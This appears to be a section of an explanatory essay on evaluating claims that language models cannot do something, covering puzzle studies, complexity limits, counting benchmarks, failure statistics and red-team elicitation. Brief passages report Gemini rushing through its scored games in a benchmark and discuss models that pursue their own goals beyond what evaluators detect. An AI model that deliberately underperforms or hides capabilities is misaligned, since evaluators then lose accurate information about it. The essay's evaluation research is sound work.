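Several other things can cause such a drop. New numbers can make the arithmetic harder, so the variants should require similar amounts of carrying and have answers of similar size. People might also reasonably wonder why the question mentions small kiwis, and only testing them can show how often the remark misleads them. A fall from 90% to 87% on 100 questions could easily be due to chance.

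Even when the drop is real and shows that the model is unreliable across wordings, the result from the wording that worked is still a lower bound on what the model can do. The same problem affects tests of what a model knows. Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Know What LLMs Don’t Know?*, compared methods for finding gaps in a model's knowledge. Shuffling the answer options could reduce a method's agreement with its own earlier results to around 40%, and different methods agreed with one another as little as 7% of the time.

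### Changing the rules of a familiar task

A counterfactual test changes a rule so that the usual answer is wrong, whereas rewording a question leaves its familiar solution intact. For example, 27 + 15 is 42 in ordinary arithmetic but 43 in base 9, because 7 + 5 makes one nine with three left over. A model that has learned how carrying works can adapt the procedure, but one that has mostly memorised sums will tend to answer 42.

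In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues tested language models on altered versions of eleven tasks, including arithmetic in unusual bases and a version of Python that numbers list items from one instead of zero. The models, including GPT-4, managed some of the altered tasks but did consistently worse than on the originals.

A large drop in performance on the altered task suggests a limit when the model clearly understands the new rule. The tester can check this by asking a simpler question, such as what comes after 18 in base 9 (the answer is 20). If the model gets that wrong, its failure at addition may come from misreading the instructions. A model may also know the procedure but need more tokens to carry it out, because it can't rely on practised answers. Similarly, someone who adds fluently in base 10 will be slow and error-prone in base 9 at first, even though they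 can add.

### The Illusion of Thinking

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025) is the best-known study of this kind and shares several authors with *GSM-Symbolic*. It tested "reasoning models", which write out long chains of thought before answering, on four puzzles. The researchers chose puzzles so that they could set the difficulty exactly, check every move with a simulator and avoid questions that might be in the training data.

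| Puzzle | Task | Difficulty setting | Moves in the shortest solution | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks between three pegs, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | N disks | 2ᴺ − 1 | From about 7 or 8 disks |
| Checker Jumping | Swap red and blue checkers along a line with one empty space | N checkers of each colour | (N + 1)² − 1 | At about 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
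| River Crossing | Ferry pairs of actors and agents across a river, never leaving an actor with another's agent unless their own is there | N pairs | 11 for three pairs | From 3 pairs, for most models |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks | N blocks | Depends on the arrangement | About 30 blocks for DeepSeek-R1 |

The main models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 and V3, with OpenAI's o3-mini in some experiments. All are now outdated. Shojaee and colleagues collected 25 answers per model at each difficulty level and allowed up to 64,000 tokens. On easy puzzles, models without reasoning did at least as well as reasoning models and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on medium puzzles. On the hardest puzzles, accuracy fell to zero with or without reasoning, and extra attempts didn't help.

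Two findings seemed especially damaging. The models used more thinking tokens as the puzzles got harder, but began using fewer near the point where their accuracy collapsed, even though most had plenty left. Giving the models a step-by-step algorithm for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping made little difference, even though they then only had to carry it out. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that such models "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

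### Typing, impossible puzzles and code

Within days, Lawsen (2025) published the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short comment written largely by Claude Opus. It argued that the models were failing because of how the test was designed.

One objection was that the answers were too long to fit within the token limit. At about 10 tokens per move, a list for 12 disks needs around 41,000 tokens and a list for 13 needs around 82,000, which is over the limit. Lawsen's first draft wrongly assumed that models had to repeat the whole list as they reasoned, which put the limit at about 7 disks and would have explained the collapse. After readers pointed out the error, Lawsen acknowledged in a corrected version that most models collapse well before they reach the limit. He suggests instead that they choose to stop, and quotes a model that broke off a Hanoi solution "to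 avoid making this too long".

Shojaee and colleagues answered in a revised version of their paper. They dropped puzzles with more than 12 disks and pointed out that the models usually made their first error long before the end of the list of moves. With 8 disks, which take 255 moves, the first error came around move 40. This is fairly strong evidence against Lawsen's explanation, because if a model shortens its answer, the moves it does write should still be correct.

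Another possible cause of the collapse is the randomness with which a model picks each token. Shojaee and colleagues turned off this randomness for DeepSeek-R1 and the collapse remained, so random slips can't fully explain it. But in Blocks World, turning it off moved the collapse from 30 blocks to 4.

Lawsen's second objection was correct. With a boat for three people, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs, and the original study had marked the models wrong for not finding one. Shojaee and colleagues removed the unsolvable puzzles, but argued that their conclusion still held because most models were already failing at three pairs. Lawsen also noticed that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than a valid one, while the grader accepted any valid solution. A model that followed the instructions might have wasted effort looking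 for the shortest one.

Lawsen asked four models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5) for a short program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. He reports very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, but from only a small number of trials. Shojaee and colleagues replied that programs for these puzzles are well known and probably in the training data. They compared the models to a student who wants to use software in a calculus exam, when the teacher already has the answer and wants to see whether the student understands the method.

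Both sides have a point because they are considering different sets of methods E. A user who needs the list of moves can get it from the program, so the failures don't set an upper bound on what the model can do with code. But reproducing a famous program doesn't show that the model can keep track of a thousand moves by itself. A puzzle with no published solution would better test whether the model can work out an algorithm.

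### What the reruns found

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments with these objections in mind. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, so that no single answer was long. The model still began to fail at around 8 disks. Two copies working together did worse, struggling with as few as 4 disks and often making legal moves back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

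The same study tested only solvable River Crossing puzzles. Gemini solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs, which can take 200 moves, when the boat held four people. It also had little trouble with two or three pairs and a two-person boat, although most of the models in the Apple study had collapsed at three pairs. The hard cases were four and five pairs with a three-person boat, where few sequences of moves work. The number of pairs was therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and plotting results against it could mislead even if every puzzle was solvable.

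With a different scaffold, a model could solve much larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles. In November 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* reported an error-free solution for 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves. The scaffold made a separate request for each move, discarded suspicious-looking answers and kept sampling until one answer led the others by a set number of votes.

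Voting works well when a model is usually right and its errors are random. Suppose it picks the right move 92% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise. If the scaffold waits for a lead of three votes, the right move wins with probability

1 / (1 + (0.08/0.92)³) ≈ 99.9%

But if the model picks the right move only 40% of the time, the same vote lowers that to 23%.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the winning strategies for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, had them make one move per request, and measured how often each step went wrong. In Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% at every step. In Checker Jumping, it was nearly perfect on most steps but failed a few more than half the time. One such step is enough to ruin a solution, and the models usually repeated the same mistake, so voting didn't help much. Different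 models struggled with different steps, which suggests that the difficulty of those steps doesn't come from the puzzle itself.

Pushkin and Abbé's own scaffold has the model look further ahead when its answers differ. It requests eight moves at a time, starting from both the current position and the previous one, and chooses the next move by vote. With 13 checkers of each colour, this raised o4-mini's success rate from 0% to 76%. Each solution used about 7 million tokens, compared with 460,000 for one request per move. GPT-5.2 solved 80% of puzzles with 17 checkers of each colour.

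Part of the Apple result is still valid. Reasoning models from early 2025 became unreliable at around 8 disks when they had to list the moves without tools, and neither the token limit nor the length of a single answer fully explains this. The impossible puzzles were worthless as evidence, and the River Crossing collapse at three pairs was specific to the models tested. The suggestion of a fundamental barrier now looks weak, because models with new scaffolds have gone far past the reported limits. Pushkin and Abbé did put the winning strategy in their prompts, but Shojaee and colleagues had found that supplying an algorithm alone made little difference. These reruns don't show where current models fail. Even the most recent used GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort, and OpenAI has since released several stronger models.

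### How far models can count

At the hard steps in Checker Jumping, the models usually chose the right move but then copied the board incorrectly, dropping or adding a checker in a long row of the same colour. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the checkers would help, as it does for Hanoi disks, but they haven't tested this.

*A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) studies the same weakness more directly. Dai and Fan show a model without tools a string such as "a, a, a, a" and ask how many times the letter appears. They start with one item and add one at a time, asking once at each length, and stop when the model is clearly wrong more often than right. The model's counting capacity is the length up to which it usually gives the exact number. They find it by fitting two success rates to the whole series of answers, one above 50% and one below, so an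 isolated error doesn't count as the limit.

The 296 measurements covered 205 models, counting the same model with and without reasoning as two. The median capacity was 50 items, and the highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning. Current models aren't reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 could count to about 620, but its successor, Opus 4.7, only to about 157. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 96. The median rose from 35 for models released in 2023 (only four) to 56 for those released in 2026.

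Some of these numbers are lower bounds. Each answer had a limit of 8,192 tokens, including the reasoning, and in 38 measurements the model mostly ran out of tokens instead of giving a wrong number. Dai and Fan mark these capacities with "≥" and leave them out of the median. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, has a capacity of 36 without reasoning and "≥72" with it. Raising the token limit fourfold for 16 such configurations increased their capacities by a median of about a dozen items, and ten of them still ran out of tokens.

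In a side experiment, a tight token limit made Claude Sonnet 4.6 seem worse at counting than it was. With a limit of 128 tokens, it appeared to lose count at between 39 and 65 items, depending on the answer format, because it had started writing out its count and the limit cut it off. With 8,192 tokens, it could count to more than 300.

Some models may also have done worse because they were told to give a single number with no explanation, much like the weaker prompt in the multiplication example. But reasoning models can work through a problem before they answer, and reasoning didn't help much here. Across the 77 models that Dai and Fan tested with and without reasoning, the median change was zero, although reasoning used 224 times as many tokens in the median pair.

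Their explanation is that written notes don't help when the items are identical. A model can write "50 so far", but nothing in the string marks where the fiftieth item was. When the steps are distinguishable, current models can do far more of them. Claude Sonnet 5 has a counting capacity of 89, but it kept a running total through 320 additions and subtractions without reaching a limit. Long multiplication is closer to keeping a running total, since every partial product can be written down and found again.

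Dai and Fan also varied how the string was written. Sonnet 5's capacity fell from 89 to 19 when they separated the letters with section signs (§) instead of commas, so 89 shouldn't be treated as its limit for counting in general. The ranking of models was still fairly stable. Across 16 models and 11 versions of the string, differences between models accounted for 77% of the variation, and the choice of version for 6%.

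Tools would change the result if the string were in a file, because a one-line program could do the counting. If the string is only in the prompt, the model first has to copy it into the tool. In Dai and Fan's tests, two models started making copying errors after a few hundred items.

How counting relates to other work is less clear. Dai and Fan found that counting capacity correlated with METR's time horizons even after they adjusted for general ability, but they compared only 24 models and found the correlation after screening 66 benchmarks. They don't claim that a model has to count well to work as an agent. In six open models, they also found that a weaker signal of the count remained in the early layers after the answers went wrong. The signal wasn't accurate enough to give the exact number, so it doesn't show that the correct answer was still present inside the models.

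### Practising a board game

Counting problems test whether a model can keep track of something during one task. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tests whether a model can improve from one attempt to the next. Its benchmark, EBR-bench, uses Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure card-based game about exploring a wilderness and completing objectives. A model that has seen little of the game in training has to learn it from the rules and from experience.

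Each model plays the opening part of the game 10 or 30 times. It gets the rulebook, a database of the cards and a map, and it can take notes. Its instructions are to maximise its score on the last 20% of games, so it is free to experiment in the others. Epoch AI tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro over 30 games and found almost no sign of improvement. All three scored far below an expert player, who completed 20 of the 21 objectives.

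The detailed results suggest why. In this game, "fatigue" removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round to fatigue, and random play loses 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1, because they often went after objectives without dealing with threats first. They also tried few of the 32 basic deck types, though the best deck may be able to score twice as much as the worst.

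After 20 practice rounds, Gemini judged itself ready for the scored games and ended the next four rounds as quickly as it could. This may be a failure to plan its learning, but it also means the flat curve doesn't fully measure what Gemini could have learned from 24 serious attempts.

Epoch AI also gave the models a strategy guide based on an experienced player's advice. With it, the models completed 2 to 3.5 more objectives, which Epoch AI called a modest gain for what was essentially the answer key. After publication, it wrote a better guide with more specific step-by-step instructions, which raised scores by more than the first had. The small gain was therefore partly due to the quality of the first guide. The main finding still holds, because the models hadn't worked out the advice for themselves.

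The human comparison is limited so far because it relies on one experienced player's recollections. Epoch AI guesses that beginners would complete between 0 and 8 objectives in their first game. The expert's score shows that the game can be mastered, but nobody has yet measured how much ordinary people improve over 10 or 30 games. Epoch AI says more rigorous human tests are under way.

The paper also warns that better elicitation might produce better results. The main experiment used a simple ReAct scaffold, and a few informal trials with code execution, Claude Code and Codex didn't significantly improve performance. Three leading models of mid-2026 didn't learn this game under those conditions. The tests didn't include GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released two months later.

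### A checklist for failure claims

These studies suggest what to check before accepting that a model can't do something:

1. Every problem has a solution, and the instructions ask for the same thing that the grader checks. Testers can run a solver first or choose a task that is always solvable. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) used only Tower of Hanoi for this reason, with up to 8 disks, the range in which Shojaee and colleagues had reported an almost complete collapse.

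2. The model has enough tokens and time to finish, and the report separates wrong answers from missing ones. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), 35% of requests to GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting failed before the model returned anything. Those are spurious failures, and they were concentrated at the setting where the model solved the most puzzles.

3. The tester tries more than one prompt and reasoning setting. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), a study of mazes, found that GPT-5.5 solved 15 with no reasoning and 92 at low effort. Anthropic's models solved between 2 and 6 at every setting tested, which is better evidence of a weakness than one bad score would be.

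4. People attempt the same task under similar conditions. Someone writing out 255 Hanoi moves by hand might also make a mistake, so the comparison should include their time, their tools and how much practice they have had.

5. The models are current, or the claim names the models and gives the date. In the maze study, GPT-5.4 solved 13 of the 16 hardest mazes at both low and medium effort, and the paper took this to mean that the rest required different capabilities. GPT-5.5 then solved all 16.

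6. The report shows how success changes with difficulty, including levels that the model can handle. A score of zero on one hard set could mean that the model is far from succeeding or that it fails just beyond its limit. If it also fails the easiest version, the set-up is probably broken.

7. Someone can repeat the result. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of rules with chains of exceptions, originally reported that GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort got 7 of 11 cases right, and suggested that its accuracy depended on how much it reasoned. When the study's own code turned out not to reproduce the result, a new run with the same 11 cases and the same reasoning setting gave 11 correct answers. The paper withdrew the claim and put the original score down to a probable fault in the harness.

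## Mathematical limits and what they apply to

A claim of failure can pass every check on that list and still cover only the methods someone has tried. A theorem can also cover untried methods. If someone proves that no network of a given design can compute a certain function, the result holds for every setting of the weights, so no better prompt or fine-tuning run can overturn it. The result sets an upper bound on C for every method in E that meets the conditions of the proof, but many everyday methods don't meet them.

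### A fixed number of layers

Most language models are transformers, which process text in layers. Each layer updates all the tokens at the same time, first combining each token with information from other tokens and then applying a further calculation. An 80-layer model therefore does 80 rounds of calculation before it produces its next token, whether the prompt contains ten tokens or a hundred thousand.

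The complexity class TC0 describes what this kind of parallel work can achieve. Roughly, a problem is in TC0 if enough simple processors working side by side can solve it in a fixed number of rounds, however long the input is. More exactly, the processors are logic gates in a circuit, and each gate computes AND, OR, NOT or MAJORITY, which gives 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. The circuit's depth, which is the longest chain of gates from input to output, must stay the same as the input grows. The number of gates can grow no faster than a polynomial of the input length, such as its square or cube.

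In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a transformer that answers in a single pass, with no intermediate text, can solve only problems in TC0. They assume "log precision", meaning the number of bits in each internal value grows with the logarithm of the input length. For a million tokens, that is some multiple of 20 bits, enough to record the position of any token but far too few to hold the whole text. A circuit of fixed depth can average many such values, so it can reproduce one layer. Stacking a fixed number of layers gives a deeper circuit whose depth is still fixed.

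*Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (2024) shows that transformers stay within TC0 even with very high-precision arithmetic. Merrill and Sabharwal also constructed a transformer that can carry out any TC0 circuit described in its prompt. The prompt can therefore determine which TC0 problem the model solves, but it can't take a single pass beyond TC0.

### Problems that are probably out of reach

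To show that a single pass can't solve a problem, someone also has to show that the problem lies outside TC0, and this step relies on unproved conjectures. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) points out that nobody has proved that any problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time lies outside TC0. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, August 2026) still lists as open whether TC0 contains all such problems.

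The table lists some problems that researchers believe are out of reach. Each is among the hardest in its class because it is "complete", meaning that every other problem in the class can be converted into it.

| Problem | Complete for | Out of reach in one pass if |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking five objects through a series of rearrangements; evaluating a logical formula | NC1 (circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length) | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
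| Deciding whether a path connects two points in a network | L (very little memory) | TC0 ≠ L |
| Solving a system of linear equations | P (polynomial time) | TC0 ≠ P |
| Deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula | NP (solutions that a computer can check in polynomial time) | TC0 ≠ NP |

Each class contains the ones above it, so if TC0 ≠ NC1, as most complexity theorists believe, all four rows follow. Someone who doubts that conjecture can still accept the weaker conjectures in the lower rows.

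One limit does not depend on any unproven conjecture. Merrill and Sabharwal cite a 1999 proof by Eric Allender that the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers, lies outside the strictest version of TC0. The 2024 result places transformers inside that version, so no transformer can calculate permanents of every size in a single pass, though few users will ask a model to do this.

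### What written steps add

When a model writes out its reasoning, each token is fed back in as input. Every token therefore adds another full pass through the layers, and each pass can build on earlier results. In the main proof of Li, Liu and colleagues' *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), each token records the output of one gate in a circuit, and the model computes the next gate by looking up the values it needs in what it has already written. With T tokens, it can evaluate a circuit of T gates, however deep the circuit is.

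The bound now depends on the number of steps, which Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, studied in detail. The table combines their results with those of Li and colleagues:

| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
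| Proportional to n | Everything a finite automaton can do, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

A finite automaton is a machine that reads its input once, moving among a fixed number of states.

A logarithmic number of steps adds little because the model can write so few different sequences in that many steps. For an input of n = 1,000 tokens, log₂ n is about 10, and ten yes-or-no tokens can form only 1,024 sequences. A parallel circuit can try all of them at once and keep the one the model would have written.

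Polynomial steps make transformers powerful in theory but can require a very large number of tokens. With n² steps, where n is the input length, a transformer can decide whether a path exists between two points in a network of one-way links. For a network description of 10,000 tokens, that means writing 100 million tokens, as many as the largest budget in the UK AI Security Institute's experiments. A bound of this kind depends directly on B in the definition of capability.

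The proofs that more steps help also use models that differ from standard ones. Merrill and Sabharwal assume an idealised form of attention, the mechanism by which tokens gather information from one another, and slightly change how the network rescales its internal values. Li and colleagues allow different weights for each input length. The results are therefore a less certain guide to what a standard model can do. The 2023 upper bounds don't depend on Merrill and Sabharwal's changes.

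### Five balls and a thousand swaps

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal illustrate the difference with a document that describes a long series of swaps between numbered balls and then asks where one of them ended up. Suppose there are five balls, with ball 1 in position 1 and so on, and four swaps:

| Instruction | Balls in positions 1 to 5 afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | 1 2 3 4 5 |
| Swap positions 1 and 3 | 3 2 1 4 5 |
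| Swap positions 3 and 5 | 3 2 5 4 1 |
| Swap positions 2 and 4 | 3 4 5 2 1 |
| Swap positions 1 and 5 | 1 4 5 2 3 |

Ball 5 ends up in position 3. A model that writes out the right-hand column needs only the previous line and the next instruction to produce each new line, so later lines are no harder than earlier ones. A thousand swaps take a thousand short lines.

In a single pass, the model has to work out the final position from the instructions within its fixed number of layers. It can save time by combining neighbouring instructions in pairs, so the first two swaps become one rearrangement, the next two become another, and so on. Each round halves the number of rearrangements left, so a thousand swaps take ten rounds and a million take twenty. The number of rounds still grows with the input, and if TC0 ≠ NC1, no method can do this in a fixed number of rounds.

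This is hard because the order of the swaps matters. If a document instead describes someone flipping a light switch many times, the model only has to determine whether the number of flips is odd or even, which is in TC0. But any other state-tracking task in the same family can be converted into tracking rearrangements of five or more objects, according to *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025). Following the variables in a computer program can involve the same problem, as can following a chess game from a list of start and end squares. Standard chess notation, which also names the piece, may make the game easier to follow.

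Li and colleagues trained small transformers on five-object rearrangements. Without written steps, the models' accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5. With the intermediate arrangements written out, even models with few layers could learn the task. To test whether the written steps helped only by giving the models more to learn from, Li and colleagues trained another group to predict the same intermediate arrangements without reading them back. Those models consistently did worse than the ones that could use what they had written.

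Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal proved that state-space models, a rival design that includes Mamba, also stay within TC0, and found that they too failed to learn rearrangements with a fixed number of layers. A simple recurrent network, which reads tokens one at a time and updates its state after each, needed only one layer. These results support the 2022 paper's explicitly speculative suggestion that any design as easy to run in parallel as the transformer will have similar limits.

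### From the theorem to a deployed model

The 2022 paper states that its proof doesn't cover a model that reads its own earlier output. Nearly every chatbot does this, even when it writes an ordinary paragraph. The theorem is most relevant when a model has to give a very short answer immediately, as with the number-only prompt in the multiplication example. It can't explain the collapses in *The Illusion of Thinking*, because the reasoning models there wrote thousands of tokens.

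Tools take a deployed model further from the theorem's conditions. A model that can run code can write a short program that tracks the thousand swaps one by one on an ordinary computer. External memory also helps by storing intermediate results between calls to the model. If E includes either of these, a bound on the network alone is not a bound on C.

The theorem also concerns inputs that grow without limit, whereas real models have a maximum input length. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025), the authors calculated how far a fixed number of layers could go:

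| Layers | Longest input for any task a finite automaton can do | Largest network for deciding whether a path exists |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 107 symbols | 128 points |
| 80 | 440,000 symbols | 2.1 billion points |

Between these two depths, every four extra layers double the possible input length for the automaton tasks, and every two double the possible size of the network. These figures are lower bounds on what such a transformer could express, because they come from one particular construction and a better one might need fewer layers. In principle, an 80-layer transformer could follow hundreds of thousands of swaps in a single pass without contradicting the theorem. Making a model wider is much less efficient because, under the usual conjectures, a model with a fixed number of layers could do these tasks on longer inputs only if its width grew faster than any polynomial in the input length.

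The theorem also has a stricter standard for solving a problem than most users do, since a transformer must give the right answer for every input of every length. A model that makes one mistake in a million would fail that standard but could still be very useful. Merrill and Sabharwal note that some of the problems stay hard even when an approximate answer is enough, but showing this requires a separate proof for each problem.

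### What a network could compute and what it learns

An impossibility result, which shows that no setting of the weights can compute a function, applies to every trained model that meets its conditions. Proofs that a transformer can express a function usually choose the weights by hand, and gradient-based training may not find a suitable setting even though one exists. These proofs therefore don't establish a lower bound on what any particular model can do.

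Multiplication, for example, lies in TC0, and Li and colleagues proved that sufficiently wide transformers can express everything in that class without written steps. The model in the opening example, which gets only 12 of 100 products right when it replies with the number alone, hasn't reached this theoretical limit. More likely, its training never produced a reliable method for multiplying in one pass. The same probably applies to counting a few hundred identical letters, since counting is easy for circuits with majority gates. Fixed 16-bit or 32-bit arithmetic does make counting in a single pass impossible for long enough inputs, but the theorem that shows this doesn't give the length.

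Written steps can make a task easier to learn even when the model doesn't strictly need them. Li and colleagues trained transformers to add a series of numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 7, which a transformer can in principle do in a single pass. Models with few layers learned the task for sequences of moderate length, but they did much better when they wrote out the running remainder, especially on long sequences.

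Training results sometimes match theory closely. When Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on hard automaton tasks for their 2025 paper, the number of layers needed for successful training grew with the logarithm of the input length, as predicted. The result is encouraging for small networks trained on one task, but a language model trained on general text may never learn the method that such a network finds. Kolaitis and Sengupta call relating the formal results to trained models a central challenge for the field.

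### How much of a concept words can carry

In the preprint *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) use "upper bound" to mean an empirical estimate, not a proven limit. They measure how well one language model can convey a concept to another and extrapolate the results to stronger models.

The transmitting model is given a prompt such as "Does this joke end with a surprise?" and labels a set of texts yes or no. The receiving model is given only the texts and labels, and writes a prompt that could have produced them. The transmitting model then applies both prompts to new texts. If the two sets of labels agree well, the concept has been communicated.

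A concept might fail to get through only because the original prompt was poor, so Spangher and colleagues search for the best one. They collect short instructions that improve the model's behaviour, combine them, and estimate how many useful instructions the search has missed. The method comes from ecology, where researchers use repeat sightings to estimate how many species they haven't seen. If S is the number of instructions found, f₁ the number found exactly once and f₂ the number found exactly twice, the estimated total is

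N = S + f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1))

With 40 instructions found, 12 of them once and 8 twice, the estimated total is about 47, so roughly seven are missing. Spangher and colleagues then extrapolate how much those seven would improve the prompt.

The study tested 1,270 concepts from areas such as humour, creative writing, peer review and news, using 14 open models with 1.2 to 73 billion parameters. For each concept, it plotted how well the models conveyed the concept against their general ability, then fitted a straight line or an S-shaped curve with a ceiling. A concept counted as "bounded" if the 95% interval for its ceiling lay entirely below the level at which the three best models conveyed simple rules, such as whether a text contains a question mark. The models already convey 321 concepts, are still improving on 884 and are bounded on 65. A high share of the bounded concepts depend on identity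 or on membership of a social group, such as a comedian's voice.

The bounded result held up under some checks. Giving the receiver 90 labelled texts instead of 30 didn't help. All 65 concepts also stayed below the threshold with GPT-5.6, which is far stronger than any of the 14 models, so the ceiling is less likely to come only from using small, older models.

But the estimate depends on several assumptions. The search has to cover the kinds of prompt that matter, yet it leaves out changes that don't break down into separate instructions, such as a different tone or persona. The method also assumes that the benefit of adding instructions levels off. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that the formula for missing instructions tends to give too low a number. The estimate may therefore be too low to serve as an upper bound, since a better prompt could exist than it allows.

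The measure can also mislead because it tests whether the receiver recovered the rule the transmitter applied, even if that rule was a poor version of the concept. A transmitter that labels every long joke as surprising could get an excellent score. The classification of individual concepts is also uncertain. When Spangher and colleagues resampled their data, 163 of the 1,270 concepts had less than a 60% chance of landing in the same group. Some of the concepts still improving may level off later, since fitting an S-shaped curve to every concept predicted the strongest model's results slightly better than choosing between a curve and a line.

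Spangher and colleagues found published studies of human agreement for 37 of the 65 bounded concepts, and in 28 of those studies people agreed moderately or highly. This suggests that at least some people can grasp the concepts, although most people in such studies only label examples and don't have to infer someone else's rule from them. In their preprint, the researchers call the limits "executor relative", meaning that they depend on the kind of model that runs the prompt. The bounds are therefore forecasts for language models trained in broadly the current way, and a new training method could overturn them without contradicting any theorem.

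## From failed attempts to a claim of inability

Most claims that a model can't do something are based on a task the model failed every time it was tested, not on a theorem. Someone then has to decide how strongly those failures support the claim.

If the model's true success rate is p and its attempts are independent, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester can work out the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. A model with a higher rate would have succeeded at least once more than 95% of the time, so the 95% upper limit after zero successes is

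p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For about 30 or more attempts, the limit is close to 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. The limits in this table come from Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *REIN*. The last column shows how many further attempts would give a user at least an even chance of success if the true rate equalled the limit.

| Failed attempts, with no success | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Further attempts for an even chance |
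|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31.2% | 2 |
| 16 | 17.1% | 4 |
| 32 | 8.9% | 8 |
| 64 | 4.6% | 15 |

Huang and colleagues train models to say "I don't know" when they lack an answer. A model attempts each question 16 times, and if every answer is wrong, training rewards it for saying so. But a question the model gets right one time in ten has a 19% chance of producing 16 failures in a row. Huang and colleagues therefore describe the boundary between what a model can and cannot answer as specific to the current model, its sampling settings and the number of attempts, and warn against reading it as proof that the knowledge is missing.

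Even with a limit of 4.6%, a user who makes enough attempts could succeed. If the true rate is at the limit, a user who makes another 64 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. The same is true for any n, because the formula sets the limit at the rate that gives n attempts a 95% chance of at least one success. To show with 95% confidence that a user who makes 100 attempts has less than a 1% chance of success, a tester would have to make about 30,000 attempts without a success.

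The limit also covers only the configuration tested. Thirty thousand failures without a calculator would be no evidence about how the same model performs with one. If the tester tried 64 different tasks once each, the limit applies to the average success rate over tasks like those, and the model might still solve one rare kind every time.

### The case against upper bounds

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, summarized the objection as "sampling can show the presence of knowledge but not the absence." In an early example, Google's PaLM models were tested on Web of Lies, a logic task from the BIG-Bench collection. With the standard prompt, models of every size scored about 50%, the same as guessing, so a larger model seemed unlikely to do better. When Suzgun and colleagues (2022) had the models write out their reasoning, scores rose steadily with size, from about 45% to about 100%.

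Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a failure is generally weak evidence that a model lacks a skill. They accept that a success proves a lower bound on capability, but evaluators have no principled method for telling whether they have found the best way to use a model. A new scaffold can turn failures into successes, as Naptime did for GPT-4 Turbo, and so can further training.

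They add that models can learn from the material in a prompt. Suppose a dangerous project needs five skills, and a model narrowly fails a separate test of each. Those failures may not show that the model is incapable of the project, because it might learn what it lacks from a manual that the user pastes in.

Evaluators also have to know what to look for. Many use red teams, people or programs that attack a system to find its weaknesses. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reports that the kind of risk named in a red team's instructions affected what the team elicited about as much as the choice of model did. If a team told to look for fraud finds no sign of weapons knowledge, the instructions may be the reason.

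Barnett and Thiergart are right about an unlimited E, but few decisions depend on an unlimited E. When the worry is misuse, they say, evaluators need to consider only what people could get the model to do. A test could in principle determine this, provided the evaluators are better than the attackers at finding dangerous uses. Barnett and Thiergart judged that the evaluations of 2024 fell well short of that standard. They are more pessimistic about a model that pursues its own goals, since it might use skills that no human evaluator has found.

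### A red team that stands in for the attackers

Joshua Clymer's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* (Redwood Research, 2025) explains how a test for misuse could succeed. The developer replaces the people it is worried about with a red team that is at least as capable, then treats the red team's best result as the most those people could achieve. Whether this is fair depends on how the two groups compare in labour and skill. In Clymer's example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors outnumbers the likely pool of lone terrorists, and each contractor is probably more skilled than a terrorist.

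This approach narrows E from every possible method to the methods that a stated group of people could find. The red team's result is an upper bound over that smaller set if the team searches it at least as well as the group would. Evaluators can give themselves an advantage by using versions of the model that attackers can't get, such as one without safety training or one fine-tuned for the dangerous task.

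Barnett and Thiergart point out that such advantages last only while the developer keeps the weights secure. Someone who steals the weights, or downloads them from a public release, has much the same advantages as the evaluators. They also doubt that a red team could match a government with specialists and a large budget, and outsiders can't easily find out what such a government can do.

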